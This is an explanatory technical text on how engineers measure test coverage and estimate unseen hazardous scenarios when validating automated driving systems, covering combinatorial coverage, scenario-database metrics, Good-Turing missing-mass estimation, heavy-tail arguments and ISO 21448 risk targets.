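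Even calculating the coverage can be hard when some combinations are impossible. For example, a car cannot be in the second lane of a one-lane road, so engineers have to leave that case out of the denominator. For full combinations, this means counting the solutions of a set of logical constraints, which has no known efficient general method. For fixed k, software only has to check whether each of a manageable number of combinations appears in some permitted scenario. That check can still be slow in the worst case (the problem is in the class NP), but without constraints the whole calculation is fast.

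Choosing new data efficiently is harder. Cheng and colleagues prove that for k = 3 it is NP-hard to decide whether a single new scenario can raise coverage to a given level, even without constraints. Their software therefore uses an integer-programming solver to find the scenario that raises coverage the most, adds it, and repeats. This procedure does not guarantee the smallest possible set of scenarios.

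The software was tested on a camera system that detects the car in front, using six conditions: weather, curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there was a vehicle ahead, and whether there was an oncoming vehicle. The classes of these conditions formed 69 possible pairs. The software started with five existing images and reached full coverage by generating six more with a driving simulator. This shows that software can find and fill gaps in a data set. The experiment measured coverage, so it gives no evidence that the new images revealed more detection errors than six random ones would have.

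### Testing the parts of the driving function separately

Functional decomposition reduces the number of parameters that have to be combined in a test. Engineers divide the driving function into stages: perceiving and classifying objects, predicting what they will do, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Each stage has its own tests, with pass criteria derived from a criterion for the whole system, such as "no avoidable collision". For example, the position of the sun affects the cameras but not a planner that receives a correct list of objects, so the planner's tests can leave it out.

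Amersbach and Winner calculated the reduction in tests for their nine scenarios, eight from PEGASUS and one based on a 2016 Tesla accident in Switzerland. For 3-wise coverage, the number of tests fell from 6.8 million to 50,000, a factor of about 130. For 10-wise coverage, it fell from 6.7 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^13, a factor of about 20.

The saving comes partly from the smaller parameter lists, which halve the suite when t is high but enlarge it when t is low, because every stage needs its own tests. Sharing perception tests between scenarios on the same kind of road also saves more than half the suite at low t, but adds tests from t = 9 upwards. A further reduction comes from using a lower t, on the assumption that failures within a single stage need fewer coinciding conditions than failures of the whole system. Lowering t by one cuts the suite by about a factor of ten, so much of the saving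 depends on this assumption, which nobody had the data to check.

The parameters and step sizes were also assumptions, which Amersbach and Winner described as slightly arbitrary. They expected other choices to change the absolute numbers but not the comparison. However, Amersbach (2020) concluded in his dissertation, *Functional Decomposition Approach*, that the possible saving depends strongly on the required coverage and the discretisation. The Opel figures support this later view. Weber and colleagues found a reduction factor of 45 for 3-wise coverage and 30 for 10-wise, compared with 130 and 20 in the Darmstadt calculation. Their reduced suites still contained 30,000 and 3 × 10^12 tests, respectively.

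The method's main assumption is that separate tests of the stages can replace tests of the complete system. Amersbach and Winner left this to be proved. For example, the perception stage may be allowed up to half a second to recognise a motorcycle, while the planner is tested with objects it receives without delay. Both stages could pass their tests, yet the complete system may brake too late. To prevent this, engineers have to include the permitted delay in the planner's tests, along with every other perception error that affects planning. Neither stage's tests will cover an error the engineers fail to anticipate.

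### Required and feasible numbers of scenarios

Another way to set the size of the suite is to convert the test distance into a number of scenarios. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) estimated how many scenarios correspond to the distance that a statistical proof of safety would require. They found a gap of about one order of magnitude between this number and the number that engineers could feasibly simulate.

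For example, if a statistical proof needs 6.6 billion km and a vehicle cuts in once every 10 km, that distance contains 660 million cut-ins. Simulating 660 million cut-ins with the gaps, speeds and weather of real traffic would provide similar evidence about cut-ins. The engineer does not have to know how many conditions interact in a failure, because combinations appear in the sample about as often as they do on the road.

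This removes the assumption about t, but the method still needs representative scenario catalogues and adequate models of perception sensors. Amersbach and Winner describe both as unsolved problems. The feasible number is also an estimate that depends on assumptions about simulation, so cheaper computing could narrow the gap without solving either problem.

They suggest that combining the approach with other ways of reducing the effort could make the number feasible. However, the factor of 20 to 130 from functional decomposition cannot simply be applied to the tenfold gap, because it describes the reduction in test suites that cover parameter combinations. Those suites shrink when the scenario has fewer parameters. The size of a statistical sample depends on the failure rate to be shown and the confidence required, not on the number of parameters.

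### What happens between the grid points

A test suite can contain every combination on a grid of parameter values and still miss a failure between two grid points. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, points out that combination coverage can only be defined for discrete parameters, but real scenarios also have continuous ones.

Testing on a grid is sound if the behaviour of the ADS changes gradually as the scenario parameters change, and engineers know how fast. Suppose the smallest distance between the car and the motorcycle during the manoeuvre changes by at most 0.2 m for each metre of initial gap. On a grid with 5 m steps, every gap is within 2.5 m of a tested one, so the smallest distance is within 0.5 m of the one measured in that test. If the car stayed more than 0.5 m away in every test, it cannot hit the motorcycle at any gap in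 between.

This reasoning fails when the system's behaviour changes abruptly. An ADS contains many thresholds, for example where it switches from gentle to emergency braking or decides that a detected object is real. Suppose it switches tracking from one sensor to another at a gap of about 12 m, and loses the motorcycle for half a second whenever the gap is between 12.0 and 12.5 m. The tests at 10 m and 15 m both pass. A failure band half a metre wide, placed at random on a grid with 5 m steps, has a 10% chance of containing a grid point. If the failure also requires two other parameters to lie in bands a tenth of their grid steps wide, the chance falls to 0.1%, even with full 3-wise coverage.

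Some methods therefore use combinations only for the discrete parameters and search the continuous ones separately. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (2023) fixes values such as the weather and vehicle type but leaves gaps and speeds as ranges, from which software draws samples. A thousand random gaps between 5 and 80 m would have a 99.9% chance of including one in the half-metre band. If two more parameters had to lie in bands equally narrow relative to their ranges, a thousand samples would have only about a 0.03% chance of finding the failure.

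*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* describes a method that uses simulated annealing instead of plain sampling. For each combination of discrete values, it searches the continuous ranges for more critical results, occasionally accepting a less critical one to avoid getting stuck. This works well when scenarios with parameter values close to those of a collision are near misses. In the tracking example, gaps of 11.9 m and 12.6 m both look safe, so their results do not guide the search.

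*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage without grid points, as the share of the scenario space's volume for which engineers have verified safety. A single test point has no volume, so tests add no coverage without a proof about the region around them. If gaps ranged from 5 to 80 m and engineers proved a cut-in safe at every speed for all gaps above 30 m, coverage would be 67%. The remaining third would contain the most dangerous cut-ins, but the percentage would not reflect this because volume does not depend on how hazardous or how common a scenario is.

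Any claim about untested parameter combinations requires some knowledge of the system. Hungar's *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* derives a criterion for sufficient coverage from assumptions about the system's internal workings and how safety can be expressed mathematically. One simple assumption is a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour changes as the parameters vary. The manufacturer then has to show that this limit holds, which is much easier for a braking controller with a few documented thresholds than for a neural network.

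The placement of the grid points also matters. Weber and colleagues took the distribution of each parameter from a traffic simulation of 3.7 km of motorway near Frankfurt, because they found it extremely difficult for experts to predict ranges and probabilities. They divided each distribution into classes of equal probability and tested the median of each class, so the test points are close together where values are common and far apart where they are rare. With ten classes, 5% of cut-ins have a shorter gap than any of the tests. In the earlier example, only 2% of motorcycles cut in at less than 10 m, so none of the tests would include such a gap. Engineers can add shorter gaps by hand, but they still need to know the exposure of those gaps to judge how much a failure there matters.

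## Measuring recorded driving data and estimating what it lacks

Engineers use recorded traffic to learn how often short gaps occur and to define most of their scenario categories and parameter ranges. Whatever the recordings lack will probably be missing from the tests too. Engineers can measure how well a database covers a list of scenarios they have drawn up, but they have to estimate how much traffic lies outside the list.

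### Four measures for a scenario database

For databases of recorded scenarios, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposed four measures. Tag-based coverage compares the database with the ODD. Engineers describe the ODD with a set L of tags, such as "rain", and a set C of scenario categories, such as "cut-in". They also choose a number n of examples that they want for each pairing of a tag with a category. If N(l, c) is the number of scenarios in category c that have tag l, the tag-based coverage is

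Σ min(n, N(l, c)) / (n × |L| × |C|),

where the sum runs over all pairings, and |L| and |C| are the numbers of tags and categories. As in k-projection coverage, the minimum keeps a surplus from offsetting a shortage.

The other measures show how much of the recorded traffic the categories capture. Let T be the set of recorded time instants and M(t) the number of scenarios in progress at time t. The time-based coverage is

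Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × |T|).

With n = 1, this is the share of the recorded time during which at least one scenario is in progress.

Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario:

|A ∩ B| / |A|.

Here A is the set of relevant road users, for example everyone who came within 50 m of the car, and B is the set of those who take part in a scenario. A vehicle counts as covered even if its only scenario took place while it was far away. Actor-over-time coverage corrects this by counting only the time when the road user is relevant:

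(1/|A|) × Σ_a (1/|T_a|) × Σ_t min(1, K(a, t)).

T_a is the set of instants t at which road user a is relevant, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include a at time t. A lorry that stays within 50 m for ten seconds and is in one scenario for four of those seconds contributes 0.4 to the average.

All four measures are percentages that can reach 100%. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae recommended measures of this kind in 2015, because the number of kilometres driven or failures found has no known maximum. But a measure can reach 100% only if someone has first written a finite list to compare the data with.

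### What the measures found on German motorways

De Gelder and colleagues applied the measures to highD, a data set of more than 40,000 km of driving by cars and lorries, filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the automated car and assumed it could see 100 m. Software found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The most common category was following a vehicle that drives at a steady speed (102,308 scenarios), and the rarest was merging into a lane between two vehicles (819). Eighteen tags described the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles.

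The rarest of the 180 pairings had 12 examples, so tag-based coverage was 100% at n = 10. Nine pairings had fewer than 100 examples, and the published counts give a coverage of 96.6% at n = 100.

Each pairing joins one tag to one category, so the measure does not account for combinations of tags. For example, a database might contain 20 cut-ins, ten in rain by day and ten in dry weather at night. With the tags "rain", "dry", "day" and "night", its coverage at n = 10 is 100%, although it has no cut-in on a rainy night. Full t-wise coverage at t = 2 would require one.

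All 2,992 cut-ins in the experiment have the tag "car", and 2,273 also have the tag "truck", because the tags record which kinds of vehicle were nearby. The counts therefore do not show how often a truck cut in. The data contain no motorcycles, but coverage is still 100% because none of the eighteen tags is for them. An engineer who added one would lower the score to 94.7%.

Time-based coverage was only about 75%. For the rest of the time, either there was no other vehicle or no other vehicle's behaviour matched any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the coverage to 100% without adding any knowledge about traffic. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a single category called "driving on a motorway" would do the same. The "no leading vehicle" category would also slightly lower the tag-based coverage, because none of its scenarios could have the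 tag "same lane in front".

The actor-based results are more useful for finding gaps. Among vehicles ahead in the same lane, coverage was complete within 10 m but not within 15 m, because it missed the second vehicle in the queue, which can be close in a traffic jam. Coverage fell substantially when de Gelder and colleagues included vehicles behind the car, because merging into an occupied lane was the only scenario with a vehicle that stays behind throughout. In the PEGASUS example, the car had to brake for the motorcycle without being hit by the vehicle behind it. Actor-based coverage can reveal that a cut-in category leaves out the vehicle behind when it records only the vehicle cutting in.

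These coverage scores rise if the software that finds the scenarios reports events, such as cut-ins, that never happened, and fall if it misses real ones.

### Counting traffic by exposure

None of the four measures accounts for how common a condition is on the road. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, describes an ODD coverage measure that does, which Weissensteiner and colleagues published in 2023. This measure divides the ODD into logical scenarios and weights each tested parameter range by the share of traffic that falls within it. It assumes that the scenarios together cover the ODD completely and that engineers know the distribution of each parameter.

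In the earlier example, 2% of motorcycles cut in with a gap under 10 m, so tests of all longer gaps would have an exposure-weighted coverage of 98%. This is the share of real traffic that resembles the tests. The share of risk they cover could be much lower, because the missing 2% may well contain most of the collisions.

The measure is calculated separately for each parameter, so it overstates coverage. Suppose the tests cover 99% of the distribution of each of the 22 cut-in parameters. If the parameters are independent, only 80% of cut-ins have all 22 values inside the tested ranges, and the tests may not include the combinations of values that occur in those cut-ins. Engineers could use the joint distribution instead, but estimating it takes far more data with each added parameter. According to the review, researchers therefore often assume independence. That assumption is doubtful for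 speed and gap, because many drivers leave more room when they drive faster.

### Newer tools for finding gaps

To include combinations, engineers need a fuller description of each scene. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represent a scene as a graph. Each node is a road user, and each edge shows whether one vehicle leads, follows, drives beside or comes towards another. They defined 18 small graphs of typical patterns and used software to search for them in 17,000 scenes of real city traffic from the Argoverse 2 data set and 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes.

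The differences between the two data sets showed what the simulation lacked. A vehicle leaving the lane ahead at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Even where both sets contained a pattern, the simulated traffic could lack a range of speeds, such as 12 to 15 m/s for a vehicle in the neighbouring lane. Mühlenstädt and Bause also counted which patterns occur together. The largest difference they report is for following combined with overtaking, which appeared in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. However, overtaking is not among the 18 patterns they list, so it is unclear what they counted. The comparison uses the real recordings as the standard, so it cannot reveal situations missing from both sets.

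A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label each scene, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a study by Stanford University and Nuro, which develops automated vehicles. The researchers trained a model that processes images and text to mark which of 68 kinds of traffic conflict a scene contains. They then used its labels for 80,000 scenes to train a much smaller model, also called SCOUT, which uses data that the vehicle's perception software has already computed and takes about seven seconds per scene. The smaller model's F1 score, which combines missed and false labels into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. A largely automated process produced the reference labels, so the scores do not directly measure agreement with people.

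Labelling errors matter most for rare conflicts. If a conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes, and the software detects all 10 but also reports the conflict in one of every 1,000 scenes without it, the database appears to hold about 100 examples, of which about 90 are false. That would be enough to meet tag-based coverage at n = 100.

Engineers can fill a known gap with synthetic scenes. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one that Nuro produced from a text description for this purpose. A synthetic scene raises coverage but adds no evidence of how often the situation occurs, and somebody has to think of the situation first.

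### How much data rules out a missing category

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated completeness as a coupon-collector problem. The classic version is about someone who buys football stickers at random and wants to know how many it takes to own each one at least once. Here the stickers are scenario categories, and each recorded scenario is a purchase. The method has five steps:

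1. Engineers assign the recorded scenarios to categories and calculate the share of each.
2. They add a hypothetical category that nobody has seen, with probability p, and scale down the others so that the total is still 1.
3. A simulation draws scenarios at random until every category has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times.
4. The required sample S is the number of draws within which a chosen share τ of the runs, such as 95%, had found every category.
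5. If the engineers have recorded more than S scenarios without meeting a new category, they stop collecting.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four sets of categories. They based the six-category city set on American recordings and made up the other three sets. The table gives the number of samples required for τ = 95%.

| Known categories | Probability of the rarest | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
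|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, motorway | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45, motorway | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | about 333,000 |
| 6, city | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30, city | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Formula ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p) | | 2,994 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The formula in the last row needs no simulation. It is the zero-failure bound with scenarios in place of kilometres, so at 95% confidence it gives about 3/p scenarios.

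Most of the simulated results agree with the formula. The clearest exception is the city set with 30 categories, which needs 46,007 samples for p = 0.001, about fifteen times the formula's 2,994. Half of its known categories have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the simulation continues until all of them have appeared. But engineers have already recorded these categories, so 2,994 samples are enough to check whether a more common one is missing.

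At p = 0.00001, the two motorway sets exceed the formula's result by 11%. Rare known categories cannot be the cause, because those sets have none. The published numbers at both 95% and 99% confidence fit a probability of 0.000009, so the simulation may have used a slightly smaller probability than the table states.

The motorway set represents 50,000 recorded scenarios in 45 categories. Ruling out a missing category that occurs with probability p = 0.0001 per scenario, at 99% confidence, requires 46,561 scenarios, so the engineers could stop recording. For p = 0.00001, the requirement rises to 512,982, and they would have to continue. Hauer and colleagues describe the first result as a 99% probability that no such category exists. Strictly, it means that a category this common, if it existed, would have had a 99% chance of appearing in the data.

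They leave the choice of p to the engineers and say that choosing it is difficult. If a scenario lasts ten seconds and the car drives at 100 km/h, 30,000 scenarios correspond to about 8,300 km, which is easy to record. But a category with p = 0.0001 would occur about once every 2,800 km. Someone who drives 10,000 km a year on motorways would meet it three or four times a year, so a missing category just below this threshold could still cause many accidents in a large fleet.

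### When many rare categories are missing

The formula applies to one missing category at a time. Suppose traffic contains 10,000 unusual categories, each with a probability of 0.000001. Each is a hundred times rarer than the threshold of 0.0001, but together they make up 1% of traffic. In 50,000 recorded scenarios, engineers would record about 490 of these categories and miss more than 9,500. They could truthfully claim that no missing category reaches the threshold, yet about one in 105 further scenarios would belong to a category they had never seen.

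In the full simulation, the 490 rare categories would now be on the known list and would raise the required sample size, as they did in the city set. The engineers would learn that they needed more data, but not what share of traffic was missing from their list.

Engineers can get a stronger result by fixing the list of scenario categories before they collect the data, as in the VVM validation step. If 50,000 new scenarios all fit the list, the total probability of all missing categories is below 0.006% with 95% confidence. If even one scenario does not fit, this bound no longer applies, and the engineers need an estimate that allows for new categories.

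### The Good-Turing estimate

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses the usual name for the total probability of everything absent from a sample: the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimator for it in 1953, which grew out of his wartime work with Alan Turing on the Enigma cipher. In the form that *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) gives, it is

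missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of scenarios in the sample and f₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once.

This works because each scenario in the sample can be treated as the next one met on the road, with the other n − 1 as the data recorded so far. Its category is new if none of those n − 1 scenarios belong to it, which means that the category appears exactly once in the full sample. This is true for f₁ of the n scenarios, so f₁/n estimates how often the next scenario will belong to a new category.

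If 40 categories each appear exactly once among 50,000 scenarios, the estimated missing mass is 40/50,000, or 0.08%. One in every 1,250 scenarios would then belong to an unseen category. If each scenario lasts ten seconds, a car would encounter one about every three and a half hours. In the example with 10,000 unusual categories, about 476 would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 0.95%, which matches the true value.

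The error of the estimate depends on the traffic. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 50,000 scenarios, that is a typical error of 0.35 percentage points, several times the estimate of 0.08%. The error is usually much smaller when few categories appear only once. If 40 categories do, that count varies by about six from one sample to another, which changes the estimate by little more than 0.01 percentage points.

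The estimate does not show how the missing mass is divided among the unseen categories. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes this total from the probability of each unseen outcome, which has to be estimated by other methods. With 50,000 scenarios, the formula for a single category implies that any one missing category likely has a probability below 0.006%, so a total of 0.08% must come from at least a dozen categories. Engineers looking for what they have missed should therefore expect many different situations.

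A category with only one or two recordings isn't much use for testing either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with too few examples in the data. By the same reasoning, the share of traffic in categories with fewer than three examples is about the share of recorded scenarios whose category appears at most three times. If 40 categories appear once, 25 twice and 15 three times, they account for 40 + 50 + 45 = 135 of the 50,000 recorded scenarios, or 0.27%, which is more than three times the missing mass.

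In practice, engineers will recalculate the estimate as they collect data and stop collecting when it is low enough. This makes the final estimate too low, because they are most likely to stop when f₁ is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The paper develops the bound for finding new kinds of failure in AI systems, but notes that it also applies elsewhere, for example to unobserved animal species.

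The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that new kinds appear less often than some rate u. The gambler's money grows slightly with each familiar result and shrinks with each new kind. If the true rate were still u or higher, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. Once the money has grown that much, the tester can rule out a rate of u or higher with 95% confidence. New kinds are common early in testing and would ruin a single bet made at the start, so the method divides the stake among bets that start at different times.

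### Dependent recordings and finer categories

The simple forms of these calculations assume that the scenarios are independent draws from the traffic in which the ADS will drive. Recordings often break this assumption. If thirty cars pass the same broken-down lorry, a data set that treats each car in turn as the automated one contains thirty scenarios of a broken-down lorry. The category then adds nothing to f₁, although the engineers have observed only one such event. Many such repetitions make the missing mass look smaller than it is. Engineers can instead count each event once, but this leaves them with a much smaller sample.

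The choice of recording sites introduces a similar error. Hauer and colleagues point out that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that are common in mountains. Likewise, data from six motorway sites may give a good estimate of which scenarios have not yet been recorded at those sites but a poor estimate for the rest of the network.

The result also depends on how finely engineers divide traffic into categories. With a single category called "driving", nothing can be missing. If every recorded scenario gets its own category, each category appears only once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) worked between these extremes, training a neural network to sort the highD scenarios into 64, 128 or 256 categories and then applying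 the coupon-collector method.

With more categories, the scenarios within each became more alike. Roßberg and colleagues reported on a poster that the error in reconstructing test scenarios fell from 4.40 with 64 categories to 2.70 with 256. Each category also became rarer, so the method required more data. If all categories were equally common, seeing each at least once with 95% confidence would take about 460 scenarios for 64 categories and 2,200 for 256. Real categories are not equally common, which raises both numbers.

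The network assigns every scenario to the nearest category, so it cannot identify a scenario that fits none of them. Because its traffic data consist of positions and speeds, it would put a lorry with projecting steel beams in the same category as other lorries, as happened in the VVM check. A coarse list of categories makes the completeness figure look better, but the engineers then have more to prove about the differences within each category.

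### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Even a good estimate of the missing mass may not help engineers reduce it. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this with two imaginary worlds. In both, an automated vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and repairs every fault that appears. The examples in Koopman (2018) differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are:

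| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | Very long, if the repairs work | 1.01 million miles |

The developer meets about a thousand surprises during the test in either case. Repairing them removes nearly all the danger if there are few kinds of surprise, but makes almost no difference if there are many. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) describes this limit as a ceiling that could make it impossible to reach safety through a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare events together make up a substantial part of the total.

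The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish between the two cases. With few kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimated rate of new surprises would be close to zero. With many kinds, about 990 would appear exactly once, giving an estimate of one new surprise per 1.01 million miles. In the second case, the developer would know that the repairs had achieved little, but would have to drive about 69 billion miles to encounter half the kinds and halve the rate.

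Li and colleagues note that without assumptions about the distribution, a tester cannot state in advance any upper bound on the missing mass below 100%, because for any amount of testing, some distribution has so many rare kinds that nearly all of them remain unseen.

Whether real traffic resembles the world with many kinds of surprise is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. His example also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. An ADS that learns to stop for any large object in its lane can deal with a fallen ladder, a sofa and a loose horse after a single repair. If every repair covered a hundred kinds, a thousand well-chosen repairs could cover all 100,000. According to the post on the heavy-tail ceiling, generalising from recorded data to classes of unusual situations will help, but vehicles will probably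 also need to be robust in situations nobody foresaw. To find out whether a repair covers a whole class, engineers have to test it on members of the class that they did not use to make the repair.

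## How ISO 21448 argues about unknown hazardous scenarios

The main activities in ISO 21448 are also searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, changing the system and testing the change. A manufacturer that follows the standard must also state in advance how much risk is tolerable, and then argue that the risk from scenarios nobody has found stays within that limit. This argument matters for approval because UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems requires assessors to be competent in the standard (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). A German regulation also accepts compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

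### Hazards without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a brake controller or an error in its software. It is based on the assumption that the car is safe as long as every part does what the engineers specified. This assumption can fail for an ADS, because a working camera may still miss a motorcycle against a low sun. ISO (2022) therefore defines a separate goal, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers told the system to do, such as a missing rule for an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the camera's difficulty with low sun.

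The standard applies to emergency braking systems and to driving automation from level 1 to level 5. It covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road at level 2, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives an example of such abuse, in which a driver fools a hands-on-wheel sensor with a substitute hand.

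### Four areas of scenarios

Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the ADS behaves hazardously in them:

| Area | Scenarios | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Confirm by testing that the ADS handles them |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Improve the system, restrict the function or hand control to the driver, then test again |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for them by analysis and driving, so that they become known |
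| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing specific, though the search also turns up some of these |

Suppose a test drive reveals that the ADS brakes for the shadow of a bridge. The drive moves this scenario from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous. If the engineers change the detection software and the car passes tests with other bridges, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous. They could also restrict the ODD to overcast days, which would exclude both this scenario and any unknown hazardous scenarios that occur only in sunshine.

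The scenario areas in ISO 21448 have no measured size. One common hazardous scenario may cause more accidents than a thousand rare ones, so the number of scenarios in an area is a poor measure of risk unless engineers also know how often vehicles encounter them.

### From an insufficiency to an injury

Putze and colleagues illustrate how an insufficiency leads to harm with a lorry that has plates of ice on top:

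- Functional insufficiency: the ADS is poor at recognising what the vehicle ahead is carrying.
- Triggering condition: the lorry ahead has ice plates on it.
- Hazardous behaviour: the ADS keeps its usual distance instead of dropping back.
- Hazard: the distance is too short for this lorry.
- Hazardous event: the ice starts to fall while the car is that close.
- Harm: the ice hits the car and injures the people in it.

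The insufficiency exists from the design stage, but the car can follow thousands of lorries safely before it meets one with ice on its roof. The hazardous behaviour here is an omission, and Putze and colleagues point out that omissions make up a large share of hazardous behaviour. Omissions are also easy to miss, since a test driver who has not noticed the ice will record an uneventful trip if it stays on the roof.

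### Choosing a tolerable risk

The acceptance criterion can be qualitative. ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that steers when it should not. Engineers can compare the push with that of a side wind, which drivers are known to manage. For quantitative criteria, the standard lists several rationales, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*:

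- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes, usually in comparison with human drivers.
- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*): the system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use.
- Minimum endogenous mortality: the system may add only a little to the death rate of the age group with the lowest one.
- ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable): the manufacturer keeps reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

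Engineers derive a validation target from a criterion of one injury per so many kilometres, because the criterion itself does not specify a test. The target might be a distance to drive without a certain event.

### A worked example: braking for no reason

ISO 21448 uses the example of an emergency braking system that brakes when nothing is there. The possible harm is a rear-end collision with injuries. The steps below follow the standard, but all the numbers are invented.

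Engineers first work out how far human drivers travel between such collisions by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of collisions. To be cautious, they use the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions. If the result is 10 million km and the safety factor is 2, the acceptance criterion is one collision with injuries per 20 million km.

In the simplest version of the calculation, engineers treat every unnecessary braking as if it injured someone. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound then requires 60 million km without a single one. Most unnecessary braking harms nobody, however, so the standard allows engineers to split the criterion into factors:

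A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

A_H is the tolerable rate of harm, and R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the chance that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, P(C|E) is the chance that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S|C) is the chance that the outcome is as severe as the criterion describes.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion, A_H | One per 20 million km |
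| Another vehicle is close behind, P(E\|HB) | 10% |
| Its driver cannot avoid a collision, P(C\|E) | 5% |
| The collision injures someone, P(S\|C) | 20% |
| One unnecessary braking injures someone (product of the three) | 0.1% |
| Tolerable rate of unnecessary braking, R_HB | One per 20,000 km |
| Validation target | 60,000 km without one |

The three probabilities shorten the test by a factor of a thousand. If the car completes the 60,000 km without braking unnecessarily, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the residual risk from this behaviour is at most one collision with injuries per 20 million km, provided the three probabilities are right. They must repeat the calculation for every other hazardous behaviour.

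If the car brakes for no reason at kilometre 55,000, it has failed the test. The engineers cannot make up for this by driving further, because a tester who extends the test after each failure will pass an unsafe system more than 5% of the time. A test planned from the start to allow one such event would have had to cover about 95,000 km.

### Evidence for known and unknown scenarios

Clause 10 of the standard covers known scenarios. Engineers first verify the sensors, the planning algorithms and the actuators, such as brakes and steering. They then verify the integrated system. For example, they can place a dummy load on a lorry, drive behind it at several distances and repeat the test after each software change. They use the results to evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios.

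Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. Nobody can write a test case for these, so the evidence has to come from conditions the engineers did not choose. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the recommended methods include exploring real-world scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period. If the fleet meets a new hazardous scenario, engineers add it to the known ones. If it drives the whole test distance without hazardous behaviour, they can put an upper limit on how often such behaviour occurs, whatever triggers it. They need routes and weather that represent the ODD, and observers or software that can recognise hazardous behaviour, including omissions such as following an icy lorry too closely.

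An annex to the standard describes a way to reduce test driving by measuring how often a triggering condition occurs separately from how often the ADS fails when it does. Suppose the ADS may hit an object lying in its lane at most once per 10 million km, and recordings show that a car meets such an object no more than once per 10,000 km. The ADS may then miss at most one object in 1,000. If engineers establish both the encounter rate and the miss rate with 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence. Establishing the miss rate takes about 3,700 encounters without a miss. On public roads that would take 37 million km, which is longer than the 30 million km of a direct test, so the method saves effort only if engineers can stage the encounters or replay recorded ones. They can do that for an object in the lane because they know about it, but they cannot stage encounters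 with an unknown triggering condition.

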